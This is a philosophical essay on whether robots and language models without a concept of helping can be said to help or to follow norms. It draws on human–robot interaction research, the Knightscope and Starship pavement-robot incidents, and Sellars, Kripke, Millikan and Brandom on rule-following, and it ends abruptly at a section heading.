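# Whether robots without a concept of helping can be said to help or to follow norms

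## The dispute over robots that say they are trying to help

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), who study human–robot interaction, argue in *Explaining in Time* that a robot's talk of norms becomes "crass and manipulative" to the degree that norms do not genuinely guide the robot from within. As an example of an explanation gone wrong, they give the sentence "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help", which a designer might have a robot say after it bumps into someone. People tend to go easy on someone who meant well, so a robot that says this may win leniency for a good intention it never had.

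Their objection is part of a wider dispute about explainable AI. Engineers have little insight into how many AI systems reach their results, especially deep neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. Researchers often respond by building a second, simpler account that approximates what the system does. Arnold and colleagues do not object to an unexplained chess program, because its moves win or lose whether or not anyone can explain them. They consider a robot on a pavement different because the people around it will act on the explanation they hear.

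### Architecture, norms and explanations

A robot's architecture is the way its components are organised, including which part handles the camera images, where the map and the goals are stored, and how all of these lead to movement. In *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Briggs and colleagues start from the premise that everything a robot can do must have a counterpart in some component. A robot that recharges itself, for example, needs a part that registers the battery level and a part that sends it to the charger when the level is low. This raises the question of which component, if any, helping figures in.

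Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that each other do so. This demand separates norms from widespread habits. For example, queuing to order coffee is a norm because people demand it of one another, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a common preference.

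A representation is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses because it stands for that thing, and that can be wrong. A delivery robot's map, for example, stands for the streets, guides the robot and can show a kerb in the wrong place. A representation of a norm would stand for a requirement, such as keeping kerb ramps clear. Malle and colleagues use a demanding definition, on which an agent has a norm representation only if it knows that the community follows the instruction and demands that it be followed. A line of code that halts the robot a metre short of every ramp would not meet this definition, though it might produce exactly the same conduct as a norm representation.

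Such a line of code could still guide the robot in a weaker sense. A norm guides an action in this sense when the action would have changed to fit if the norm, or how it applied, had been different. If the robot stops short of ramps because of a rule about ramps, deleting the rule or telling the robot that a particular ramp is closed should change where it stops.

An explanation is an account of why something happened, while a justification is a claim that it was acceptable. Arnold and colleagues imagine a robot, low on power, that stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station and it might hit the child. Someone unaware of the child would see only a robot failing to recharge. An explanation that mentions the child and the need to avoid hurting people is norm-laden, meaning that it cites a norm or a good purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the robot acted rightly. Arnold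 and colleagues want explanations to be accurate about causes, purposes and norms, and they deny that the point of citing a norm is to absolve the robot. "I'm just trying to help" blurs the distinction because people who say it ordinarily give a reason and ask for indulgence at the same time.

### Two encounters in 2019

Arnold and colleagues draw on two incidents in which a robot failed the people around it. One happened in Huntington Park, a city just south-east of downtown Los Angeles. (They place it on a boardwalk in Santa Clarita, but the report they cite, NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), describes a city park.) When a fight broke out in the car park, a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the police department's patrol robot, which was about five feet tall and had "POLICE" written on its body. She pushed its emergency alert button, but the robot told her to step out of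 the way. She kept pressing it, then crouched in front of the camera in case the robot needed to see her face. A companion eventually dialled 911. The robot continued along its programmed route, humming a tune and stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About fifteen minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman with a bleeding head was taken away on a stretcher.

The button called Knightscope, the company that leases out the robot, because the police department had not yet connected it to its own line. No sign in the park explained this. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the robot might usefully have told Guebara what its job was, which rules kept it on its path, and that only an authorised official could redirect it. If it had told her that the button did not reach the police, she might have gone to a telephone at once. The robot had some command of the language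 of norms, since "please keep the park clean" states one, but it had no means of explaining itself.

The other incident took place in Pittsburgh on 21 October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street on the university campus. In her account for CityLab (2019), a Starship Technologies delivery robot sat motionless on the kerb ramp ahead of her while other pedestrians crossed and the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She escaped by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. The university paused its tests of the robots less than two hours after she posted about it, The Pitt News reported in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship then changed its software, the tests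 resumed, and the service went live the following January, according to a Fast Company report quoted by Axios in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

Arnold and colleagues write that the robot was designed to wait at that spot for the crossing light. But Starship's spokesman told The Pitt News that the robots should wait behind the ramp, and that a mapping error at that one intersection had put this robot in the wrong place. If Starship is right, the company did have a requirement about ramps, which was misapplied because of a faulty map. It would still be unclear whether anything in the robot represented the requirement or only a set of coordinates. Neither account includes any way for the robot to notice that it was blocking someone. Arnold and colleagues conclude that when a robot lacks concepts of such norms, people have to sort out its violations afterwards, which may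 be too late to prevent harm.

Pavement robots still cause this kind of trouble. At the end of August 2026, a cluster of Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error. "Being a good neighbor in Chicago matters to us," the company added, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company was speaking for itself, and the people of Chicago can hold it to that statement. Arnold and colleagues worry most about robots that say such things themselves to the people in their way.

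### Why bystanders want reasons

Guebara had some idea of what a police robot ought to do, and Ackerman had not chosen to deal with a robot. Neither had received the instructions a customer might get. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, studied people in a similar position. The researchers sent two wheeled rubbish bins into Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, with hidden operators steering by joystick and no explanatory signs. They identified 274 interactions over ten hours and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. People wanted to know whose robots these were, why they were there and who would see the camera footage, because the answers would affect how they dealt with the machines. One man asked passers-by who was responsible and then pulled a bin to the ground.

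Some people made up answers where they had none, taking a bin's wobble on bumpy ground for a "yes". One interviewee remarked, "It seemed like the can cared about me doing what I wanted to." That impression had some basis, but only because the person controlling the bin with a joystick was trying to oblige. If people see good will in a bin that cannot speak, they will probably see more of it in a robot that says it is trying to help.

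Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people about a robot that helps clean a kitchen. Users wanted explanations in surprising situations, and they preferred short ones that stated the intention behind the puzzling action and the relevant circumstances. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that the explanations people expected from robots include ones that cite the robot's desires, its reasoning and its choice between alternatives. But a false explanation can please people as much as a true one. "I'm just trying to help" is short and names an intention, so a designer could choose it simply to give users what they like, without meaning to deceive anyone.

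### Three demands on the word "helping"

After calling such talk manipulative, Arnold and colleagues ask whether it is right to describe a robot as "helping" at all. Within a few lines they make three different demands that are easy to confuse.

The most demanding requirement is comprehension. They doubt that a robot with "no real comprehension of the concept" can be said to help, but they do not explain what comprehension would take. Presumably it includes understanding that other people have aims, that one's own actions can further or hinder them, and that unwanted aid may not help.

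Having a representation of helping in its architecture requires less of a robot than understanding help. A robot could store the rule "if someone drops an object, pick it up and hand it back", labelled as a rule of helping, and follow it reliably without grasping why anyone would want the object back.

They also call for a "clear, accountable, and shared standard" that the robot could refer to. In their example, a robot refuses a request for an answer by saying "helping is not allowed while taking the test". Everyone in an examination room knows roughly what counts as helping there, and can use that knowledge to check what the robot says. The criterion for helping therefore rests on people's shared understanding, although Arnold and colleagues add that the robot's own architecture should be able to account for it.

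A robot could meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a hospital might publish a definition of "helping" for its delivery robot and audit the robot every month, even though nobody can find a rule of helping in the robot's learned program. The hospital would have done much to establish a shared standard, but the robot might still lack the representation. It therefore matters which failure the charge of manipulation depends on. Arnold and colleagues tie the charge to norms that are not "genuine guides within a system's architecture", which is a point about guidance and representation. They mention comprehension only in a question, and present the shared standard as the least that seems necessary. So proving that no robot understands helping does not yet prove that a robot which speaks of helping manipulates anyone.

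The phrase "to the degree" also softens the charge. A robot might have a firm rule against collisions but nothing like a rule about giving aid. Talk of avoiding harm would then be well founded, and talk of helping much less so. Arnold and colleagues do not condemn every robot that cites a norm. They think their own simulated shopping robot, which plans around an explicit rule against shoplifting, may properly cite that rule.

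They also make an exception for idioms, allowing that phrases like "I'm sorry" "may not pose a problem". This excuses the apology in their sample sentence but leaves the offer of help in question. They offer no test for telling an idiom from a claim, and the distinction is not obvious. "I'm sorry if I've hurt you" responds to a particular injury, and a listener could take it as an admission of fault, while "Happy to help" is often as empty as "good morning". "I'm just trying to help" may differ because it answers the question "why did you do that?", and that answer can be wrong.

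### The argument in four steps

Arnold and colleagues do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. Whoever gives a norm-laden explanation of a robot's action asserts that the norm guided the action.
2. If the robot has no representation of the norm, the norm did not guide the action.
3. So a norm-laden explanation of what such a robot did is false or unfounded.
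4. To offer a false or unfounded explanation in order to soften blame or win trust is manipulative.

People who treat "trying" and "helping", said of machines, as shorthand for what the machine does would deny that the speaker is asserting anything about what guides the machine. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) gives them some support. Rudaz and Licoppe recorded visitors to a Paris science museum talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper said "pardon?", which it is programmed to say when it picks up sound without distinct words. Two bystanders told the girl in front of it that she had not introduced herself, and she gave her name. The bystanders had read a norm of politeness into the robot's conduct and used it to teach a child manners, and it would be odd to accuse them of a mistake about Pepper's software. But they were describing the robot from outside, whereas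 a robot that explains itself in the first person invites listeners to suppose that it has access to its own reasons.

Some philosophers also dispute the link between guidance and representation. They hold that a person can follow a rule without having it in mind, and they could say the same of a robot whose training has shaped its conduct to fit a norm. Two of the three authors, Arnold and Scheutz, have since weakened the link themselves. Their *Extended Norms* (2022) argues against locating norms solely as discrete representations inside an AI system, and holds that guidance by norms must extend across the joint activity of people and machines. If a nurse's instructions and the signs on a ward are part of what guides a hospital robot, searching only its software for a rule of helping may be too narrow.

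Step 3 follows from the two before it, so a defender of the robot's sentence has to reject one of those steps or argue that "helping" does not cite a norm. Someone who thinks helping consists in making things easier for another person can say that a robot that returns a dropped walking stick has helped, whatever its architecture contains. "Trying" is harder to defend this way, because it refers to an aim, and a robot can try without achieving anything.

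Some would say that manipulation requires an intention to steer another person. The robot may have no such intention, and its designer may have picked the sentence because users liked it. For Arnold and colleagues, the fault is that the norm is not connected to the behaviour, whatever anyone intended. Step 4 adds the aim of softening blame or winning trust, which goes beyond their wording but fits their complaint about people who receive a "mere rationalization or slogan" when they need an answer. A company's intentions can matter even when its robot explains nothing. A Knightscope executive confirmed to NBC News that the public's ignorance of what the patrol robots can do is integral to how they deter people, and Guebara was among those who did not know.

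## Following a rule without having it in mind

Step 2 of the argument holds that a norm cannot guide a robot that does not represent it. Human speech seems to provide a counterexample. English speakers say "a big red ball" and almost never "a red big ball", though few could state a rule for the order of adjectives. A defender of step 2 can reply that speakers do represent the rule, but unconsciously. That may be true of adjectives, but there are reasons to think it cannot be true of every rule.

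### Sellars's regress and the dancing bee

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), begins with the plausible idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. By obeying a rule he means doing what it requires with the intention of meeting its demand, which takes some grasp of the rule. The idea leads to an infinite regress:

1. A rule that requires an action is a sentence, and it belongs to a language that has an expression for that action.
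2. A rule for using the word "red" is therefore a sentence in a language that can talk about the word "red". Logicians call such a language a metalanguage.
3. A child who learns to use "red" by obeying this rule must already know the metalanguage.
4. By the same reasoning, the child must have learned the metalanguage by obeying its rules, which are sentences in yet another language.
5. The child would have to know infinitely many languages before learning the first.

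Saying that the child learns only to conform to the rules would avoid the regress, but it would allow the conformity to be a coincidence. To conform is to do what a rule requires, however that comes about, so a child can conform without knowing any rule. Someone who always parks on the north side of the street for the shade may conform to a parking rule they have never heard of, and the rule then has nothing to do with where they park.

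Sellars thinks the choice between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it is a false dichotomy. It rests on the assumption that a pattern can help to explain an action only if the agent has the pattern in mind and intends to produce it. His counterexample is the honeybee. After finding nectar, a scout dances in the hive at an angle from the vertical that matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Each turn and wiggle seems to occur because it belongs to the dance, yet the bee presumably has no idea of the dance as a whole.

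Sellars explains this "because" through evolution. At first some bees happened to move in this way, and the dance as a whole did not help explain why. The wiring behind the movements helped groups of bees to survive, and heredity and natural selection then spread it to all bees. A bee today wiggles at a certain point because whole dances of that kind benefited its ancestors. Sellars calls behaviour "pattern-governed" when it occurs because of its place in a pattern that the agent does not intend.

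He thinks learning can do for an individual what evolution does for a species. Adults encourage a child when she calls a tomato "red" and correct her when she calls it "green", until her speech fits the pattern they favour. The child does not need to know any rule about these words, although the adults may.

The bee also complicates guidance, which requires behaviour to change with the norm as well as with how it applies. If the nectar lay elsewhere, the bee would dance at another angle, so its behaviour does vary with how the pattern applies. But if a different code began to suit the colony better, this bee would keep dancing the old way, and only later generations might change. A robot whose makers froze its program after training is similar. It may stop correctly at new crossings, yet behave as before when the city changes the rule.

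### Plus, quus and the hoverfly

Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, so an account like Sellars's has to explain what makes one of them govern the behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Ruth Garrett Millikan sets out Kripke's version and tries to solve it.

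Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation Kripke invented that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person is now asked to work out 68 + 57. The right answer is 125 if they have meant addition by "plus", and 5 if they have meant quus.

Past answers cannot settle which rule the person meant. An instruction in the person's head would not settle it either, because the instruction could have more than one interpretation, and so could a second instruction about how to interpret the first. The person's dispositions do not help, because people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. Kripke's deeper objection is that a disposition determines what a person will answer but not what the person should answer. He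 concludes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that there is no fact about which rule the person means.

The point about instructions also applies to robots with explicit rules. A robot may store the sentence "keep kerb ramps clear", but something has to determine how that sentence affects the robot's wheels, and that cannot always be another stored sentence. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Philip Pettit makes a parallel point about judging that something is smooth or crimson. He argues that people must follow some rules they cannot define, because otherwise there would be an infinite regress.

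A defender of step 2 might answer that beneath the stored sentences there is only machinery, which follows no rules. But some machinery would use a stored sentence correctly and some would misuse it, and Kripke was asking what that difference consists in. If it consists in following a rule, step 2 cannot be true of every norm, though it could still be true of helping.

Millikan's solution is that the purposes people can state rest on unstated purposes that come from evolution. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, heading straight for a point where the two paths should cross. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, and a male accelerates at a constant rate, so the correct turn depends only on where the female's image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. The rule is to take the angle of the image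 from the centre, subtract a tenth of its speed in degrees per second, and add or subtract 180 degrees. For an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or a turn of 130 degrees in the opposite direction.

Millikan doubts that the fly calculates with any inner statement of this rule, but says it has an "unexpressed biological purpose" to conform to it. Flies have this turning mechanism partly because, in their ancestors, it produced turns that fitted the rule and so brought males and females together. A fly shows competence when its nerves and muscles, working normally, produce the correct turn, but if a gust of wind blows it round to the correct angle, it only coincides with the rule. A blind male still has the purpose, though it no longer has any disposition to make the turn. The purpose therefore sets a standard that the fly's actual behaviour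 can fail to meet, which Kripke found missing from dispositions.

Selection history is also meant to exclude rules like quus. Suppose that no male ever met a female whose image crossed his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in a certain direction. Every successful turn in history then fits both the hoverfly rule and what Millikan calls the "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that it lets the fly rest at those speeds. Millikan argues that the exception does not help explain why the ancestors succeeded, just as the colour of a red coat with a fur lining does not help explain why it keeps its owner warm. She reaches the same conclusion even if all normal flies have a blind spot at those speeds and do rest. The resting never helped any ancestor to mate, so a fly that rests at those speeds is failing to follow the hoverfly rule, even if it matches the quoverfly rule exactly.

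This reasoning works only if the quoverfly rule is the more complicated of the two, and someone with a strange enough vocabulary could describe the ordinary rule as the one with an exception. Millikan acknowledges this assumption, which depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificially assembled ones, and says that defending it is not her task. The assumption is a modest one to make about robots, because engineers already rely on it whenever they expect a machine that worked on the streets they tested to work on the next one.

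A harder objection concerns the difference between rules about the fly's retinal image and rules about objects in the world. By turning as the retinal image requires, the fly often also conforms to a second rule: "If you see a female, catch it." But it also darts after pebbles and distant birds. Millikan holds that the fly fails by the second rule when it chases a bird, because only catching females left descendants. A critic can reply that selection favoured chasing small, fast-moving things, which were females often enough. Jerry Fodor made a similar objection about frogs, which snap at both flies and small dark pellets. Millikan can answer that pellets never fed a frog's ancestors, but it is disputable whether that fact about the past determines what the frog's behaviour is aimed at now.

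Critics also object to giving history so much weight. Millikan says that the reference to evolutionary history does "all of the work" in explaining how norms come to apply to an animal. On this view, a fly that formed by chance with the same nerves as a normal fly would turn in the same way, but it would have no biological purpose and could not make an error. Likewise, two robots with identical programs could follow different rules because of something that happened before anyone switched them on. An observer would have no use for the difference unless it helped predict what the robots would do next.

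Animals can also acquire purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating something will later avoid anything with the same taste. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever avoided soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan even says that a circus poodle has a biological purpose to ride its bicycle, because it learned to ride for food through the same learning abilities that got its ancestors fed. Training can therefore give an animal a purpose that is neither natural nor good for it. In her examples, though, the training always works through a learning mechanism that evolved.

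### Whether someone has to do the correcting

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who builds on Sellars, argues that following a rule in the full sense requires people who treat one another's actions as right or wrong. A hoverfly doesn't meet this condition, because nobody tells it that it has turned the wrong way. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom rejects two simpler views. "Regulism" is the view that following a rule means explicitly formulating and consulting it, which leads to the regress of interpretations. "Regularism" is the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, explains that regularism removes the difference between being bound by a rule and merely matching it. If the person in Kripke's example answers "5", a regularist can always find some regularity that the answer fits, so no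 answer is ever a mistake.

Brandom proposes instead that norms can be implicit in what people do. People correct one another, ask for reasons and withdraw their trust, often without being able to state the rule at issue. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises his account of assertion as the view that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Someone who says the road is clear must take it back when a car appears, and others will think less of them if they refuse. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars, also stresses that rules have a social dimension.

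Bringing in a community does not obviously solve Kripke's problem, because a community has corrected only finitely many sums, and all its corrections so far fit quus as well as plus. Communities can also correct people wrongly. Millikan adds that being wrong is different from disagreeing with the community. In the game of jackstraws, a player has to lift one straw from a pile without moving the others, and whether the player succeeds does not depend on anyone's agreement. She argues that speaking truly is similar, since learning the community's language better will not correct bad judgement.

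The community matters more directly for social norms. Under the definition by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, a norm exists only if people demand conformity of one another. This requirement concerns where the norm comes from, and it doesn't follow that everything the norm guides must make such demands. A guide dog stops at kerbs because its trainers know what a blind person needs, and nobody expects the dog to give reasons or to complain when another dog fails to stop.

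### Design and training in place of evolution

Machines have no evolutionary history, so the accounts of Sellars and Millikan apply to them only if design or training can stand in for natural selection. A thermostat is the simplest test case. It turns on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature, and its manufacturer chose the mechanism because it does this. Each click therefore occurs because it belongs to a pattern that somebody wanted. If design counts as selection, the thermostat's behaviour is pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, which suggests that pattern-governed behaviour requires little sophistication.

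Millikan's 1990 account is about biological purposes, which a thermostat doesn't have. One could extend it by letting the thermostat inherit a purpose from its makers, who keep producing the mechanism because it works. A thermostat with a stuck switch would then be failing at its purpose, as a blind hoverfly does. On Brandom's account it would still follow no rule, because nobody regards it as having committed itself to 19 degrees, even if its owner gets angry at it.

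Suppose a delivery robot has a line of code that keeps its motors off until its camera detects the walk signal. The engineers understood the rule and intended the robot to wait, so they were obeying a norm when they wrote the code. In the robot, the code may do no more than hold the wheels still, even though the written rule may make the robot seem closer to following a norm. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) draws on a distinction between having a rule built into an architecture and being disposed to act in line with it. Either can occur without the other. A robot that waits only because passing cars set off its obstacle sensor has the disposition without the rule, while a robot that has the rule may seldom act in line with it because its camera is dirty.

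A built-in rule can also guide a system directly, without the system having any attitude towards the rule, which casts doubt on step 2. How the robot waits at each crossing depends on the light, and it will change if the engineers alter the line of code to suit a new traffic law. The norm therefore guides the robot through the engineers, whether or not the robot represents it as a norm.

The history of the design also helps to identify the rule. If Starship's account of the mapping error in Pittsburgh is correct, its engineers meant the robot to wait behind the ramp. The robot that blocked Emily Ackerman was then in the wrong place by that rule, even though it was exactly where its map specified. On Brandom's view, Starship was answerable for the failure. People demanded an explanation from the company, and it changed the software.

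Engineers can also leave the rule unwritten and let the robot learn. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries many movements, the program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy, the part of the program that turns sensor readings into movements, so that movements with high scores become more likely. This is probably the closest a machine comes to Sellars's child. A robot that has learned in this way to pick up dropped walking sticks and return them might succeed with new people on new floors, and nobody might find a rule about helping in its program. Each movement of its arm would still occur because of its place in the pattern of returning sticks.

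What the training selected for depends on the score. If the score comes from a camera that detects whether the stick is touching a hand, the algorithm will favour pressing sticks into hands, including the hands of people who would rather be left alone. Millikan could say that the purpose of the hoverfly's chase is to reach the female, not just to produce a retinal image, because retinal images alone never produced offspring. In this robot's training, the camera reading alone changed the policy, so her reason for looking beyond the sensor is much weaker. That reason becomes somewhat stronger if the engineers also watch the robot with real people and discard the policies that annoy them, since the remaining policy would then have survived partly because people got what they wanted.

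Brandom would require more than a score for the robot to count as following a rule. The algorithm makes a bad movement less likely, but neither it nor anyone else treats the robot as having committed itself to returning the stick. A robot that changed course when its owner said "not like that" would be open to correction in a fuller sense, though it might still have no idea that it owed anyone better behavior.

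Step 2 is too strong as a general principle, since a norm can guide a machine through its design or training. But Arnold and colleagues can still hold a narrower version. If a robot has no representation of helping, a defender of its sentence needs to show that its makers designed or trained it to help. For the robot with the camera score, the evidence would support a claim about returning objects but not one about helping. The defender could look for better evidence in the developers' records of what they scored, whom they tested the robot with and which versions they discarded.

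### Do language models follow rules or only match them?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers usually train it further, often on people's judgements of its answers. In 2025 and 2026, philosophers argued over whether the trained model follows the rules of language and reasoning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

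Even someone who accepts Sellars's account may doubt that a model follows rules after only the first stage of training. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that such a model, called a base model, produces both valid and invalid conclusions as coincidental by-products of statistically plausible language. Its training never selected for validity. When it reasons correctly, it is rather like the driver who parks on the legal side for the shade. The argument is weaker for models further trained to give correct answers, because correctness then helps explain why they answer as they do.

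Sambrotta takes the scepticism further in a commentary on the article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons". The title refers to what Sellars called the space of reasons, the practice of justifying what one says and asking others to do the same. As Sambrotta presents it, the article argues that language models show only "regularistic adherence": they conform systematically to patterns of inference without grasping their significance as norms. On this view, even the correction involved in training on human feedback teaches models only which words tend to go together. When adults correct a child, by contrast, they treat the child as having said something and as answerable for it. Sambrotta agrees and concludes that a chatbot's apparent assertions are simulations, because no agent behind them could take on the commitments that come with asserting something.

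Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, had already argued that following a rule is not a matter of having inner representations, because any representation would need interpreting. This contradicts step 2, but it does not show that present robots can follow rules. Sambrotta argues that a machine needs training that holds it responsible, and that present machines cannot receive such training because they cannot appreciate punishment or reward. It is unclear why appreciation should matter so much. A person who feels neither shame nor pride can still play chess by the rules, and an algorithm can correct a model that feels nothing. Sambrotta's stronger point is that correcting a machine's outputs is different from holding it responsible for what it says.

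*Asymmetric Communication* reaches a similar result by giving language models and people different roles. Models generate candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and people determine what standing those moves have. A model may offer a good argument, but on this account the argument becomes somebody's commitment only when a person takes it up.

Other philosophers use similar ideas to defend the models. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also works from Brandom's theory and argues that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its neural network, as long as it can justify what it says and ask others for their justifications. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, deny that reasoning has to be the symbolic process philosophers once took it to be, since language models manage many reasoning tasks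 without it. Their claim that simulated reasoning is reasoning is compatible with Sambrotta's view that a simulated assertion is not an assertion, because a person can work out a conclusion without making a commitment to anyone.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, divides the question along those lines. Leighton calls language models "norm-sensitive participants" in linguistic practice because they adjust and repair what they say when people challenge it. They are not norm-responsible agents, on this view, because they do not treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. Leighton also denies that a system needs evolved functions of Millikan's kind to take part. The distinction between sensitivity and responsibility seems to describe most accurately what the two sides have established. Sambrotta's arguments mainly concern responsibility and do little to show that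 a model's outputs are insensitive to reasons. Sambrotta objects that even partial sensitivity is an illusion, since the only norms a model responds to are statistical. But describing a model's training in terms of word frequencies does not rule out describing the result in terms of rules, just as describing a child's neurons does not rule out saying that the child follows rules.

Experiments can at least test whether models have just memorised particular answers. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and language models whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets will not disturb its customers. A quiet service dog breaks the wording of the ban but does not defeat its purpose, while a squawking parrot defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The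 researchers also wrote new stories with the same structure after the training cutoffs of the four models in this first study. They collected judgements from 115 people and ran each model 240 times.

Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected the judgements of people and of all four models, in the new stories as well as the old. In the new stories, people gave slightly less weight to the wording, which the researchers had not expected, and every model also gave it less weight. Across five experiments with 13 models, wording and purpose still influenced judgements after changes to the instructions and the answer scale. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general competence in applying rules, which memorising published examples could not explain.

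Kripke's sceptic would point out that the new stories are still a finite set, but so are the questions on any exam a human student has passed. Practical limits matter more. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often gave inconsistent answers about what is obligatory and what is permitted. For example, a model might accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted, then reject the equivalent claim that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. People also make mistakes on such questions, and newer models may do better than those of 2025.

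Nunes and colleagues also tested how models judge what others have done, which is different from acting on a rule. The difference matters for a robot that uses a language model only to talk. Such a robot might correctly tell a bystander that blocking a kerb ramp defeats the ramp's purpose, while a separate program that the language model cannot influence keeps the robot in the way.

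## What counts as a robot representing a norm

A robot that can explain what kerb ramps are for while it blocks one seems to have the norm in one component and lack it in another. Checking this requires an account of what makes an internal state represent a norm. Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost any state between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this loose usage no longer picks out anything useful to a theory. The loose usage would also make step 2 of the argument useless, since nobody could show that a trained robot lacked representations.

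### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" more narrowly. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and asks where the meaning comes from. A written sentence gets its meaning from the people who read and write it. Neuroscientists explain a rat's route by saying that certain cells in its brain stand for certain places, but those cells have no readers. Shea's answer is roughly that a state represents a feature of the world when it correlates with that feature or mirrors its structure, and when this relation helps explain how the system reliably performs a task that selection or learning has shaped it to do. Because learning counts, this account extends to trained machines more easily than Millikan's account of biological purposes does.

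Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests for language models:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature it supposedly represents.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the feature.

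Harding and Yetman both measure information by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the feature and h is the internal state. H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the feature, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose that half the times a delivery robot approaches a ramp, someone is waiting to use it. An engineer who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether someone is waiting, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the robot's internal state correctly indicates whether someone is waiting nine times in ten, both when someone is there and when no one is, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether someone is waiting.

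Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small program that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity carries the information. That alone is weak evidence of representation, because almost everything correlates with something. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, as well as about the streets. People use the map to navigate the streets but don't use its information about ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman therefore requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so enable behaviour that still works when conditions change slightly, and that the internal state carrying the information be part of the mechanism producing that behaviour.

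Harding's test for use is to remove the information about one feature and nothing else. If the system then does its task worse, it was using that information. To test for misrepresentation, researchers take a case in which the system failed, correct the state, and see whether the system now succeeds. These experiments are hard to run cleanly, since one pattern of activity can carry information about several features. Harding imagines researchers who delete a language model's information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and unknowingly scramble its analysis of the sentence's grammar as well. When the model picks the wrong verb, they attribute the error to the missing information about the noun, when the scrambled grammar caused it.

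Suppose a robot stays on a ramp while a wheelchair user approaches, and a probe finds it in the internal state that normally occurs when the pavement is empty. If engineers switch the state to "someone waiting" and the robot moves off the ramp, they have evidence that it had misrepresented the situation. If none of the robot's internal states varies with whether someone is waiting, it made no mistake about people waiting, because it never represented them. The mapping error that Starship blamed for the Pittsburgh incident would instead be a misrepresentation of where the ramp was.

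### Recording a demand and acting on one

These tests suit states that represent how things are, but a norm concerns what to do. Yetman deals only with states that are supposed to fit the world. Shea covers both kinds of representation and calls their contents descriptive and directive. A state has directive content when it brings about an outcome that helps explain why the behaviour became established. Descriptive content concerns the other conditions that explain how the behaviour succeeds. Shea suggests that the same brain cell might play both roles in a rat, registering that the rat is at a certain place and later, when active as a target, sending it there.

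A norm could be present in a robot in either of two ways. The robot might store the fact that local people demand clear ramps, much as an anthropologist records a custom without adopting it. Or it might have a state that keeps it off ramps but does not represent what anyone demands. Arnold and colleagues ask that norms be genuine guides within the architecture, so a purely descriptive record would not satisfy them. It is less clear that they also need the robot to represent the demand.

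### Knowing the norm and acting because of it

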